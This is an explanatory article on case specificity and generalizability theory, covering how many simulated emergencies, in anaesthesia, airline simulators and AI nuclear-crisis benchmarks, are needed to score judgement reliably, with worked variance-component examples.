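# Case specificity and the number of scenarios needed to score crisis judgement reliably

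## How simulated crises are used to score judgement

Case specificity is the finding that a subject's performance on one simulated problem poorly predicts the same subject's performance on another. Medical researchers named it in the 1970s. It matters wherever examiners use simulated emergencies to measure judgement. For example, anaesthesiologists treat a mannequin whose blood pressure is collapsing, airline crews fly a simulator with a damaged engine and, more recently, AI models advise a state in a nuclear crisis. Somebody may use the resulting scores to license the doctor, retrain the pilot or choose one model over another. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on how many scenarios each score is based on.

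Terms vary by field, so this section defines three. The *subject* is the clinician, aircrew or AI model being scored. A *scenario* is one simulated situation with its own score (medicine calls it a case or station, aviation an event set, and AI evaluation a task or item). A *rater* is the person, or sometimes the AI model, that scores the performance. Researchers call an AI rater an LLM (large language model) judge.

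### From script to score

Medical schools test ordinary consultations with standardized patients, actors trained to present one illness in the same way to every candidate. Actors cannot produce the vital signs of shock, so for emergencies examiners use a mannequin, a monitor and a script. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, put practising anaesthesiologists through such scenarios. In one, a patient having a minor gynaecological procedure collapses from a toxic reaction to the local anaesthetic. In another, a patient bleeds internally during keyhole surgery, out of the surgeon's sight. Two trained raters independently watched each recording and gave separate scores from 1 to 9 for medical management and for each of four behaviours (vigilance, decision-making, communication and teamwork). The behavioural score was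 the average of the four behaviour ratings.

Other tests use a checklist, usually scored as the share of items the subject completed. For *Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies*, four specialists listed the critical actions for each scenario. Some actions applied to every patient, such as checking airway, breathing and circulation, and others were specific to the scenario.

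An airline pilot's qualification can depend on a simulated flight called the line operational evaluation. It tests technical skill together with crew resource management, which is the crew's use of people, equipment and information. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flightcrew Member Line Operational Simulations* (2015), designers build the flight from event sets, relatively independent segments that each have a trigger. The sample flight has eight event sets, all in winter weather. In the fifth, an engine has a severe compressor stall at cruising altitude, and the evaluator rates nine items from 1 to 5, including whether the crew finds a suitable airport and whether it prepares the cabin staff for the landing.

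The FAA uses "scenario" for the whole flight, but here it means the event set. The eight event sets are not quite separate tests, because the crew has to deal with the bad engine from the fifth to the last. Not every such evaluation tests crisis judgement, since the flight need not include an emergency, as Parker (2018) points out in *Line Operational Simulation Development Summary*.

Grading a crew in a simulator is hard, partly because the instructor has other jobs to do at the same time. *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues* (Baker and Dismukes, 2002) describes how the instructor typically runs the simulation and plays air traffic control while rating the crew. Its example grading sheet has a column for behaviour the instructor missed while busy with something else. Instructors also differ in what they notice and how they weigh it. One may care most about how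 the crew divided up the work and another about the plan it settled on, so the two can give different grades for the same flight.

Simulated crises for AI models are usually presented as text. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, each with a fixed list of options. In the escalation scenarios, the options range from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons, and the main score is the share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Models answer with a letter, so a program can record nearly all the answers without a rater's judgement. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 games across seven crisis scenarios and reported how often each model won. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses only one scripted crisis, in which each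 of nine models makes a single decision on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch).

Unlike assessments in medicine and aviation, Jensen and colleagues supply no correct answers, so their number describes a tendency and should not be read as a grade. The statistical concern is the same, though, because another set of scenarios might have produced a different picture of the same model.

### When the ranking changes

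Suppose five anaesthesiologists each manage two emergencies, and two raters mark every performance out of 9. The marks below are invented, and the two raters always give identical marks, which real raters are unlikely to do.

| Subject | Scenario 1, mark from both raters | Rank | Scenario 2, mark from both raters | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
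| D | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

An examiner with time for only one scenario would rank B among the best in the group if they picked the first, but last if they picked the second.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). The average mark is 6 in both scenarios. Subject A is 2 points above average in the first and 1 point above in the second, and multiplying the two gives 2. The same step gives −2 for B, 0 for C and D, and 2 for E, so the total is 2. If everyone had kept the same rank, the total would have been 10, so the correlation between the scenarios is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2.

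The two raters agree completely, with a correlation of 1 between their scores, but their agreement is almost no help in predicting a subject's score in the next scenario. If a subject scored 2 points above average in the first scenario, the best linear prediction for the second is only 0.4 points above average.

Real raters don't agree perfectly, but they agree with each other more closely than a person's scores agree across scenarios. Sinz and colleagues had eighteen anaesthesiologists lead the response in two scenarios each. The two raters' marks correlated at 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for medical management, while the same person's scores in the two scenarios correlated at only 0.21 and 0.22. With only eighteen participants, the exact figures are very uncertain.

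### Reliability and validity

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between subjects. In *#AppliedMedEdMethods101*, Tavares begins with the classical equation O = T + E, where an observed score is a true score plus error. The true score is the average a subject would reach over a very long run of cases, raters and occasions, a run too long for examiners to observe.

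If two scenarios are equally hard, spread people out equally and involve unrelated luck, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of a score from either one. The invented table therefore gives a one-scenario score a rough reliability of 0.2 in that group. About a fifth of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) comes from lasting differences between the five people, and the rest comes from something else.

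*Conceptualising and interpreting reliability* (2010) defines reliability more plainly as the consistency of the outcomes if the assessment were repeated. It leaves open what counts as a repetition. Showing the same recording to a second rater measures rater agreement, while putting the subject through a different emergency measures consistency across scenarios. With AI models, researchers can also repeat the identical question, and each repetition is called a *run*. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and the answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

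A test can pass one of these checks and fail another. Cambridge Assessment's *The psychometric principles of assessment* reports that agreement between markers is often as high as 0.99 in multiple-choice exams, but that disagreement between markers may not be the most important source of unreliability in an exam. A published reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of repetition it refers to.

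Raters still need to agree. Baker and Dismukes argue that when instructors disagree, the grade depends on which instructor was in the simulator. They also warn that agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since two raters can make the same mistake.

Reliable scores are not necessarily valid. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use (quoted in a presentation by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences; NISS, 2015). If an examiner timed how fast each pilot reads a checklist aloud, the times might be consistent from flight to flight but would still be a poor guide to judgement.

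Poor reliability does, however, limit how useful a valid test can be. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, give the standard formula, in which the expected correlation between two measures is the correlation between their true scores multiplied by the square root of each measure's reliability. The one-scenario score has a reliability of 0.2, so its expected correlation with real-world performance would be about 0.45, the square root of 0.2, even if the ability behind the score completely determined that performance and the performance were measured without error.

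### Why crisis scenarios are few

The obvious remedy is to run more scenarios, but they are slow to stage. Real crises are too rare for examiners to wait for, so somebody has to stage them. Examiners also cannot divide a crisis into short questions, a hundred of which would fit in one school exam paper.

Simulated flights in aviation take a lot of work to prepare and run. The FAA wants them to run in real time as far as possible, including the quiet stretches, and the related training sessions must last at least four hours. At least two crews should test a new flight before it goes into use. Pilots should not normally fly an identical flight twice, so operators cannot rely on a single script. They must also keep the flights similar in difficulty so that one pilot doesn't get a harder exam than another. One common method is to give every event a difficulty value, add up the values and swap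 events until the total falls within a range such as 35 to 45.

Medical assessments can include more scenarios by making each one shorter. In *Performance of certified registered nurse anesthetists and anesthesiologists*, 61 specialists each managed eight of twelve scripted emergencies at five minutes apiece, so eight scenarios took only forty minutes. Five minutes is enough to recognise a problem and begin treatment, but perhaps not for much else. Sinz and colleagues doubt that simple scenarios suit a test of whether practising anaesthesiologists can manage critically ill patients, and they concede that realistic ones are hard to run in sufficient numbers. Realism probably improves validity, but it lowers reliability by limiting how many scenarios can be run.

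AI models can be tested repeatedly without a simulator or fatigue, but experts still need time to write good new crises. Jensen and colleagues collected 380,560 responses from 151 base scenarios, which two specialists in international relations wrote and further reviewers checked one by one. Jensen and colleagues multiplied the responses by changing the acting state, adding sentences about the stakes and repeating the question. They therefore treat the scenario, rather than the response, as their unit of analysis.

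### Where 0.7 and 0.8 come from

Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.7 or 0.8. Sinz and colleagues call 0.70 the minimum acceptable value for most assessments. Lance and colleagues traced the convention to a 1978 textbook by the psychometrician Jum Nunnally and found that he was much more demanding than the people citing him. He accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, where modestly reliable instruments save time and energy, and thought 0.80 adequate for basic research. He set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard when important decisions depend on a particular person's score, as they do with a licensing exam.

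The *standard error of measurement* shows what these reliabilities mean in score points. It is the typical distance between an observed score and the score the subject would average over all scenarios and raters, and it equals the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread) times the square root of one minus the reliability. On a 9-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, the typical error is 1.1 points at a reliability of 0.7, 0.9 points at 0.8, and 0.6 points at 0.9. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) rejects the usual advice that a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 makes a test precise enough for judging individuals, and recommends looking at this error instead.

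There is also some reason to distrust reliability figures that only just meet the threshold. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* examined three very large collections of published values of Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how strongly the parts of a test correlate with one another. It found more values at 0.70 than justifiable measurement practice can explain. Some researchers seem to adjust their measures until they reach the threshold, or leave results that fall short unpublished.

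So 0.7 is a convention, and a lenient one for decisions about individuals, but it gives test designers a target. They then need to work out how many scenarios and how many raters it takes to reach it. Tavares asks whether an examiner with a fixed budget should run five stations with two raters at each, or ten stations with one. Both plans produce ten ratings per subject. Which plan gives the more trustworthy score depends on how much of the error comes from the raters and how much from the stations, and an examiner can estimate both.

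## How generalizability theory calculates the number of scenarios

The oldest way to decide how many scenarios a test needs uses only two numbers, the reliability of a single scenario and the reliability the examiner wants. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910. If a score from one scenario has reliability r, the average over n scenarios has reliability

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

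Solving for n gives the number of scenarios needed to reach a target R:

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

The five invented anaesthesiologists had a one-scenario reliability of 0.2. To reach 0.8, the examiner needs (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 scenarios. A target of 0.7 takes ten, rounded up from 9.3, and 0.9 takes 36. The last few points of reliability require the most additional scenarios. Brennan (2003) calculates in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

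Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for parallel items, meaning items that measure the same thing equally well, and no two crises are interchangeable in that way. In *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, Ellis and Sijtsma show that the formula also works for long tests whose items are drawn at random from a large pool, however many different abilities the pool calls on. In their simulations, though, the formula could predict too high a reliability when the starting point was a short test of several abilities, and three or four simulated emergencies fit that description.

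A more serious problem is that the Spearman–Brown formula has only one error term, so it cannot separate error from having too few scenarios from error from having too few raters. Brennan illustrates this with a Californian science assessment in which three raters scored every student on five practical tasks, such as finding out why fish were dying in a lake. With five tasks and one rater, the reliability was 0.70, and the formula predicts 0.82 for twice as many observations. Doubling the tasks does give 0.82, but doubling the raters gives only 0.72, because most of the error came from students doing well on some tasks and badly on others, and a second rater scores the same five tasks.

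### Seven sources of variation

Generalizability theory replaces the single error term with several. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam, was the first full treatment of the theory. Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later, extended account.

Suppose every subject meets every scenario and every rater marks every performance, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. The theory writes a single mark X as the overall average μ plus seven departures from it:

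X = μ + p + s + r + ps + pr + sr + psr

Here p stands for the subject (from "person"), s for the scenario and r for the rater. The double and triple letters stand for combinations. If subject B is good in general but bad at bleeding emergencies, for instance, the second fact goes into ps. The departures are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(s) + σ²(r) + σ²(ps) + σ²(pr) + σ²(sr) + σ²(psr)

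Each term on the right is a variance component. The values in this table are invented, for marks on a nine-point scale.

| Component | What it measures | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, σ²(p) | How much subjects differ in their average over all scenarios and raters | 0.30 |
| Scenario, σ²(s) | How much scenarios differ in difficulty | 0.20 |
| Rater, σ²(r) | How much raters differ in severity | 0.05 |
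| Subject-by-scenario, σ²(ps) | How far different subjects do well on different scenarios | 0.60 |
| Subject-by-rater, σ²(pr) | How far raters favour different subjects, whatever the scenario | 0.05 |
| Scenario-by-rater, σ²(sr) | How far raters disagree about which scenarios deserve low marks | 0 |
| Residual, σ²(psr) | The three-way combination, plus everything else | 0.35 |

The subject-by-scenario component measures case specificity, and here it is twice as large as the component for lasting differences between subjects. The residual combines the highest-order interaction with random error, such as a moment's distraction. Bloch and Norman (2012) point out in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* that a design with only one observation per cell cannot separate the two.

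Only σ²(p) counts as signal when the examiner wants to know how people would do in other scenarios. Cronbach and colleagues called a person's average over all acceptable observations the universe score, rather than the true score, because it depends on which scenarios and raters the examiner would accept as substitutes. The same person can have one universe score for an examiner interested only in cardiac emergencies and another for an examiner interested in every emergency in an operating theatre.

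### Estimating the components in a G study

A generalizability study, or G study, estimates these components from real marks. The usual method is analysis of variance, which can be done by hand for a group as small as the five anaesthesiologists. The two raters who marked them agreed perfectly, so the calculation can leave raters out.

The subjects' average scores over the two scenarios were 7.5, 5.5, 7, 5.5 and 4.5, and the overall mean was 6. The squared distances from that mean add up to 6. Multiplying by two, the number of scenarios, and dividing by four, one less than the number of subjects, gives a "mean square" of 3 for subjects. Subtracting each subject's average from their two marks leaves remainders whose squares add up to 8. Both scenarios had the same average, so there is no difference in difficulty to remove. Dividing 8 by four gives a mean square of 2 for the remainders.

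The second figure directly estimates the subject-by-scenario variance, with the residual mixed in. The first figure combines lasting differences between subjects with luck, because someone who happened to get two scenarios that suited them also has a high average. Its expected value is the subject-by-scenario variance plus twice the subject variance, since there were two scenarios. So σ²(p) = (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5, and the one-scenario reliability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.2, the same as the correlation gave. Adding raters to the design means subtracting more mean squares, but the principle is the same.

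### Projecting other designs in a D study

A decision study, or D study, uses the estimated variance components to project, without new data, how reliable scores would be with other numbers of scenarios and raters. It divides every component that contains s by the number of scenarios, nₛ, and every component that contains r by the number of raters, nᵣ. A component that contains both letters is divided by both numbers. The subject variance stays the same, because averaging more marks does not make people more alike.

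If the examiner only wants to rank the subjects, the error consists of whatever could reorder them. This is the relative error variance:

σ²(δ) = σ²(ps)/nₛ + σ²(pr)/nᵣ + σ²(psr)/(nₛnᵣ)

A hard scenario or a harsh rater lowers everybody's mark equally in a crossed design, so neither appears in the formula. They do matter when the examiner compares each subject with a fixed pass mark, because a candidate may then fail just for sitting a hard set of scenarios. The absolute error variance includes them:

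σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(s)/nₛ + σ²(r)/nᵣ + σ²(sr)/(nₛnᵣ)

Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is for ranking, and the dependability coefficient is for judging against a standard:

Generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

Dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))

The standard error of measurement is the square root of the error variance, so it also has a relative form, σ(δ), and an absolute form, σ(Δ). The relative form agrees with the classical formula, which uses the spread of scores and the reliability.

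Both coefficients depend on the group as well as the test. Bloch and Norman observe that if everyone gets nine out of ten, the reliability is zero even if the raters agree completely, because there are no differences to detect. A test with high reliability in a mixed group of trainees and consultants may therefore have much lower reliability when only consultants take it, even if the typical error in each person's score is the same.

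### A worked example

With the invented components, the four designs below work out as follows for ranking.

| Scenarios | Raters | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 1.00 | 0.30 / 1.30 = 0.23 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 + 0.05/10 + 0.35/10 = 0.64 | 0.30 / 0.94 = 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60/10 + 0.05 + 0.35/10 = 0.145 | 0.30 / 0.445 = 0.67 |
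| 20 | 2 | 0.60/20 + 0.05/2 + 0.35/40 = 0.064 | 0.30 / 0.364 = 0.82 |

Ten raters on one scenario give a coefficient of 0.32, while one rater on ten scenarios gives 0.67, although both designs produce ten marks per subject. Adding raters to the single-scenario design would barely raise its coefficient. Even with unlimited raters, the subject-by-scenario variance would remain at 0.60, so the coefficient could not exceed 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33.

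Judging against a standard also requires counting scenario difficulty and rater severity as error. With twenty scenarios and two raters, the extra terms are 0.20/20 + 0.05/2 + 0 = 0.035. This brings the absolute error variance to 0.099, and the dependability coefficient is 0.30 / 0.399 = 0.75. The same steps give coefficients of 0.19 for one scenario and one rater, 0.26 for one scenario and ten raters, and 0.58 for ten scenarios and one rater.

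The relative standard error falls from 1.0 score points with one scenario and one rater to 0.25 with twenty scenarios and two raters. The subjects' universe scores have a standard deviation of only 0.55 (the square root of 0.30), so with one scenario and one rater the typical error is nearly twice the typical lasting difference among subjects.

The same components settle Tavares's choice between five stations with two raters and ten stations with one. If the same raters cover every station, five stations with two raters have an error variance of 0.60/5 + 0.05/2 + 0.35/10 = 0.18 and a coefficient of 0.63, while ten stations with one rater have a coefficient of 0.67. Tavares says more stations are almost always the better choice, because earlier studies have tended to find more error in the stations than in the raters. But five stations with two raters would be more reliable here if the subject-by-rater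 variance were more than a fifth of the subject-by-scenario variance, or above 0.12 instead of 0.05.

### Why more scenarios eventually stop helping

In the relative error formula, two of the three terms shrink as the examiner adds scenarios. The subject-by-rater term, σ²(pr)/nᵣ, does not, because its denominator is only the number of raters. If a rater tends to favour confident people, that preference affects their scores in every scenario, so adding scenarios does not average it out. The same is true if a single LLM judge marks everything.

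With an unlimited number of scenarios, only that term would be left, so the generalizability coefficient has a ceiling:

Reliability ceiling = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(pr)/nᵣ)

In the example, the ceiling is 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86 with one rater, 0.92 with two and 0.95 with three. Rater severity also stays in the absolute error, so the dependability coefficient has a lower ceiling. With one rater, that ceiling is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.75, so no number of scenarios would raise the dependability of a pass-or-fail score to 0.8.

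Rearranging the generalizability coefficient gives a replacement for the Spearman–Brown formula that takes raters into account:

nₛ = (σ²(ps) + σ²(psr)/nᵣ) / (σ²(p)(1 − R)/R − σ²(pr)/nᵣ)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the target is at or above the ceiling and the examiner needs more raters. For the invented components, the formula gives these numbers of scenarios, rounded up.

| Target coefficient | One rater | Two raters | Three raters |
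|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 scenarios | 8 scenarios | 7 scenarios |
| 0.8 | 38 scenarios | 16 scenarios | 13 scenarios |
| 0.9 | Out of reach | 93 scenarios | 43 scenarios |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a one-scenario reliability of 0.23 means that 14 scenarios are enough to reach 0.8. If the same rater scores every scenario, the examiner actually needs 38. In a test of one scenario, the subject-by-rater variance of 0.05 is negligible next to 0.60, but adding scenarios doesn't reduce it, so with twenty scenarios it is the largest remaining source of error.

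Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, shows the same effect on a smaller scale with invented essay marks. Three essay topics and two raters give a coefficient of 0.74. For six topics and the same two raters, Spearman–Brown predicts 0.85, but the full calculation gives 0.82. Spearman–Brown is too high because it also halves the subject-by-rater error, even though the number of raters hasn't changed.

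### Crossed and nested designs

An examiner can avoid the ceiling by giving each scenario its own rater. Many clinical exams do this by keeping a different rater at each station all day, so that raters are *nested* in scenarios. A rater's fondness for particular subjects then affects only one mark and averages out across scenarios.

In this nested design, the subject-by-rater variance merges with the residual, and the formula divides both by the total number of marks. With a different rater for each scenario, the relative error variance in the example is (0.60 + 0.05 + 0.35)/nₛ. Ten scenarios then give a reliability of 0.75 instead of 0.67, and fourteen are enough for 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula is accurate for this design because every source of error shrinks with each added scenario. The examiner has to find and train fourteen raters, but there is much less marking in total than with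 38 scenarios and one rater.

Scenarios can also be nested in subjects, meaning that each subject gets a different set, perhaps to stop subjects passing on the answers. Differences in difficulty then affect the ranking, because one subject may get an easier set than another. With one rater and ten scenarios per subject, using different sets lowers the coefficient in the example from 0.67 to 0.65. It would drop further if scenarios varied more in difficulty.

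Brennan recommends a fully crossed design for the G study if possible. Researchers who have estimated all seven components can add some together to project a nested exam. They cannot project a crossed exam from a G study in which every scenario had its own raters, because they cannot tell how much of the merged variance came from raters who favour particular subjects, and the ceiling depends on that amount. To cross raters with stations in practice, Bloch and Norman suggest filming every performance and having the same raters watch all the recordings.

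### Fixed and random conditions

All the coefficients so far treat the scenarios as *random*, meaning a sample of those the examiner might have used. The scenarios are *fixed* if the examiner cares only about these ones and would use the same ones next time. Doing well on them is then part of what the test is meant to measure, so the subject-by-scenario variance counts as signal instead of error.

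This can change the result greatly. For ten scenarios and one rater, the signal becomes 0.30 + 0.60/10 = 0.36 and the error falls to 0.05 + 0.35/10 = 0.085. The coefficient rises from 0.67 to 0.81, although every mark is the same as before. For a single scenario, it rises from 0.23 to 0.69. That higher figure is the expected correlation between two raters watching the same performance, and it does not indicate how the person would perform in another emergency.

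At least one condition has to be random. If the scenarios and the raters were both fixed, the error would be zero by definition, because there would be nothing left to generalize to. Brennan points out that no measurement procedure is that precise.

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who argued in 1965 that test items almost never come from random sampling, because experts choose them and no catalogue exists of all the items they could have chosen. The same objection applies to calling crisis scenarios random, since a few specialists write them to order.

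Shavelson and Webb's reply relies on exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Scenarios need not be drawn at random, as long as the examiner would be equally willing to use others in their place, without changing what the test is about. This defence seems reasonable, but it limits the conclusion. A coefficient from ten operating-theatre emergencies applies to other emergencies that the same specialists might have written for the same purpose, but probably not to a mass-casualty incident.

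The distinction also applies to AI raters. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three AI models marking 120 written requests to a professor, using four wordings of the same instructions. With one run of every combination of model and wording, the coefficient was 0.93 when the models were treated as a random sample of possible raters and 0.98 when they were treated as fixed. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about how these three models would judge.

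### How far to trust the estimates

A D study uses the variance components as if they were known, but they are estimates, and often poor ones. Shavelson and Webb call these estimates the Achilles heel of generalizability theory, but add that every theory based on sampling has the same weakness.

The estimate of σ²(p) is the most important and tends to be among the least stable. In a crossed design with raters, it comes from combining four mean squares:

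σ²(p) = (MS(p) − MS(ps) − MS(pr) + MS(psr)) / (nₛnᵣ)

If the effects are normally distributed, the sampling variance of each mean square is about twice its squared expected value divided by its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind it). The variance of the estimate is the sum of the four mean squares' sampling variances, divided by (nₛnᵣ)².

Suppose a researcher runs a G study with twenty subjects, four scenarios and two raters, and the true components are the invented ones. The formula gives a standard error of 0.17 for a subject variance of 0.30, so an estimate of 0.13 or 0.47 would be quite ordinary. Even if every other component were exactly right, the projected coefficient for twenty scenarios and two raters would be 0.67 with the lower estimate and 0.88 with the higher. Reaching 0.8 with two raters would appear to require 104 scenarios or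 9, when the correct number is 16.

Smith (1978), in *Sampling Errors of Variance Components in Small Sample Multifacet Generalizability Studies*, simulated marks from known variance components and checked how well the usual method recovered them. Shavelson and Webb report that errors in the subject variance were large unless the study had at least 800 observations in total, and that stable estimates of scenario difficulty and rater severity needed at least eight scenarios and eight raters.

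The standard error also depends on how the 800 observations are divided between subjects and scenarios. In the example, a hundred subjects with four scenarios and two raters would reduce it from 0.17 to 0.08. Twenty subjects with twenty scenarios and two raters also produce 800 observations, but would reduce it only to 0.12, because twenty people are too few to estimate precisely how much people differ. This is a problem for crisis simulation, where subjects are usually as scarce as scenarios.

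Few published G studies of emergencies come near Smith's figure, and the intervals they report need checking. In *Using Generalizability Theory to Inform Optimal Design for a Nursing Performance Assessment*, O'Brien, Thompson and Hagler (2017) had three raters score eighteen nurses in three scenarios. They report a coefficient of 0.65 with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.81. That interval matches 0.65 plus or minus 1.96 times 0.08, but 0.08 is the standard error of measurement, which describes the error in a nurse's score, not the error in the coefficient. If that is how they calculated it, the coefficient's true uncertainty is unknown and probably larger, especially on the low side.

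*Variability of Statistics in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2001) surveys several better methods, including the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates vary. Kishore reports intervals for every component, and they show how little we can learn about raters in general from only three. The estimated variance in severity between the three AI models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

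Extra marks are cheaper when software produces them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find where the variance comes from before choosing a design. A pilot may well be enough to show that scenarios matter more than raters, but it is unlikely to show whether the test needs fifteen scenarios or fifty. Repeating the same questions to the same few models would not help much with that.

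Small studies can also produce negative variance estimates, even though a variance cannot be below zero. For the five anaesthesiologists, both scenarios had an average mark of 6, so the mean square for scenarios is 0. The estimated variance in scenario difficulty is therefore (0 − 2)/5 = −0.4, where 2 is the subject-by-scenario mean square and 5 is the number of subjects. The estimate is negative because the two averages were closer together than chance alone would normally make them.

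A negative estimate of a variance component usually means the true component is small, or the study was too small to measure it. It can also mean the model is wrong for the data. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing the estimate with zero and using that zero in later calculations. This remains common, though it biases the results somewhat. Shavelson and Webb favoured Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values from the start.

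Replacing a negative estimate with zero does the most harm when the estimate is for the subject-by-rater component. With that component at zero, the ceiling formula gives 1, and the D study will project that one rater is enough to reach any target, given enough scenarios. In the invented example the true value is only 0.05, which a small G study could easily estimate as zero or less. An examiner who accepted the zero estimate would plan 13 scenarios with one rater to reach 0.8, but would get 0.71.

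## Consistency across simulated medical cases

Before the 1970s, most research on how doctors solve clinical problems looked for a general skill that would work equally well for chest pain and a rash. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported that a doctor's success varied a great deal from case to case, which they called case specificity. Success seemed to depend more on what the doctor knew about the particular problem than on any general method.

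Norcini (1985) noted the same inconsistency in patient management problems, written simulations in which candidates chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Scores on one problem typically correlated poorly with scores on another. Scores on these problems also had only low to moderate correlations with instructors' ratings of the same people, but this result is hard to interpret because the scores were so inconsistent. The two measures may have assessed different things, or both may have been too unreliable to correlate strongly. If each had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between what they measured would produce a correlation of only 0.5.

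*Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, by Norman, Tugwell and colleagues, described very low correlations in performance across problems as "a consistent finding". *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes Christine McGuire's complaint from 1985 that many examiners had kept looking for a general problem-solving skill despite "a mind-numbing torrent of studies" with the same result.

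### Standardized patients

The list of options in a paper problem can prompt candidates to ask questions they would not have thought of. Standardized patients removed these prompts, but performance still varied from case to case. Petrusa, Blackwell and colleagues, in *An objective measure of clinical performance*, put 204 medical students through 17 cases in under four hours and again found case specificity. Colliver, Markwell and colleagues (1990), in *Case Specificity of Standardized-Patient Examinations*, broke clinical competence into components and examined the consistency of performance on them within and between cases.

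*Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments* (Vu and Barrows, 1994) reviewed the large exams of this kind. They had 3 to 25 stations of 5 to 40 minutes each and tested 40 to 260 candidates. Their generalizability coefficients ranged from 0.41 to 0.85, but most were around 0.50 to 0.60. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an exam with a coefficient of 0.50 would have to be four times as long to reach 0.8, and one with a coefficient of 0.60 would have to be 2.7 times as long.

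Disagreement between raters affected reliability less than variation across cases did. With careful training and detailed checklists, agreement between raters scoring the same performance was between 0.68 and 0.79. Vu and Barrows attributed the modest reliability coefficients largely to candidates doing well on some cases and badly on others. This happened even when all the cases came from one specialty, and even when two patients had the same disease but complained of different symptoms.

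### Six emergencies in thirty minutes

Most of those consultations were not emergencies. For *Reliability and Validity of a Simulation-based Acute Care Skills Assessment* (2003), Boulet, Murray and colleagues simulated ten five-minute emergencies on a mannequin, including a heart attack, a collapsed lung and a severe asthma attack. The analysis covered 24 final-year medical students and 13 first-year residents, who each managed one of two sets of six scenarios. The two sets shared two scenarios. Two doctors and two nurses scored every video against a checklist of fewer than twenty actions, with more points for more important actions.

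Raters agreed closely, with a reliability across raters of 0.97 for the first set of scenarios and 0.95 for the second. Subjects were much less consistent across scenarios. The subject-by-scenario variance was about twice the variance between subjects in the first set and nearly five times in the second. With six scenarios and four raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.74 for the first set and 0.53 for the second. Using one rater instead of four would have lowered these to 0.69 and 0.46.

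The gap between the two sets is large, given that both came from the same ten scenarios and the same four raters. Subjects' scores on the trauma scenario, which was in both sets, correlated at 0.64 with the total for the other five scenarios in the first set, and at 0.20 in the second. With 19 people in one group and 18 in the other, some of this gap is probably chance. Even a careful study of this size can therefore give two quite different answers to how many scenarios are enough. With two raters, reaching a coefficient of 0.7 would take 6 scenarios according to the first set and 16 according to the second.

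### Eighteen practising anaesthesiologists

Final-year students may be uneven because they have yet to learn much of emergency medicine, so one might expect specialists to be more consistent. Sinz and colleagues tested this with 18 volunteers from a larger study of 263 practising anaesthesiologists, who were attending courses to maintain their certification. Most of the 263 led the response to one emergency and assisted a colleague in another, but the 18 volunteers agreed to lead twice.

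All eighteen participants managed the toxic reaction to a local anaesthetic. Ten also managed malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs, and the other eight managed the hidden internal bleeding. The participants had practised for an average of about eight years since finishing their training, though half had never taken part in a simulation. Two of seven raters, all of whom had passed a demanding certification, scored each video.

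As reported earlier, each person's scores in the two scenarios correlated at only 0.21 for behaviour and 0.22 for medical management (the "technical" score), well below the agreement between raters. Contrary to what Sinz and colleagues expected, communication and teamwork did not carry over from one emergency to the next better than medical management did.

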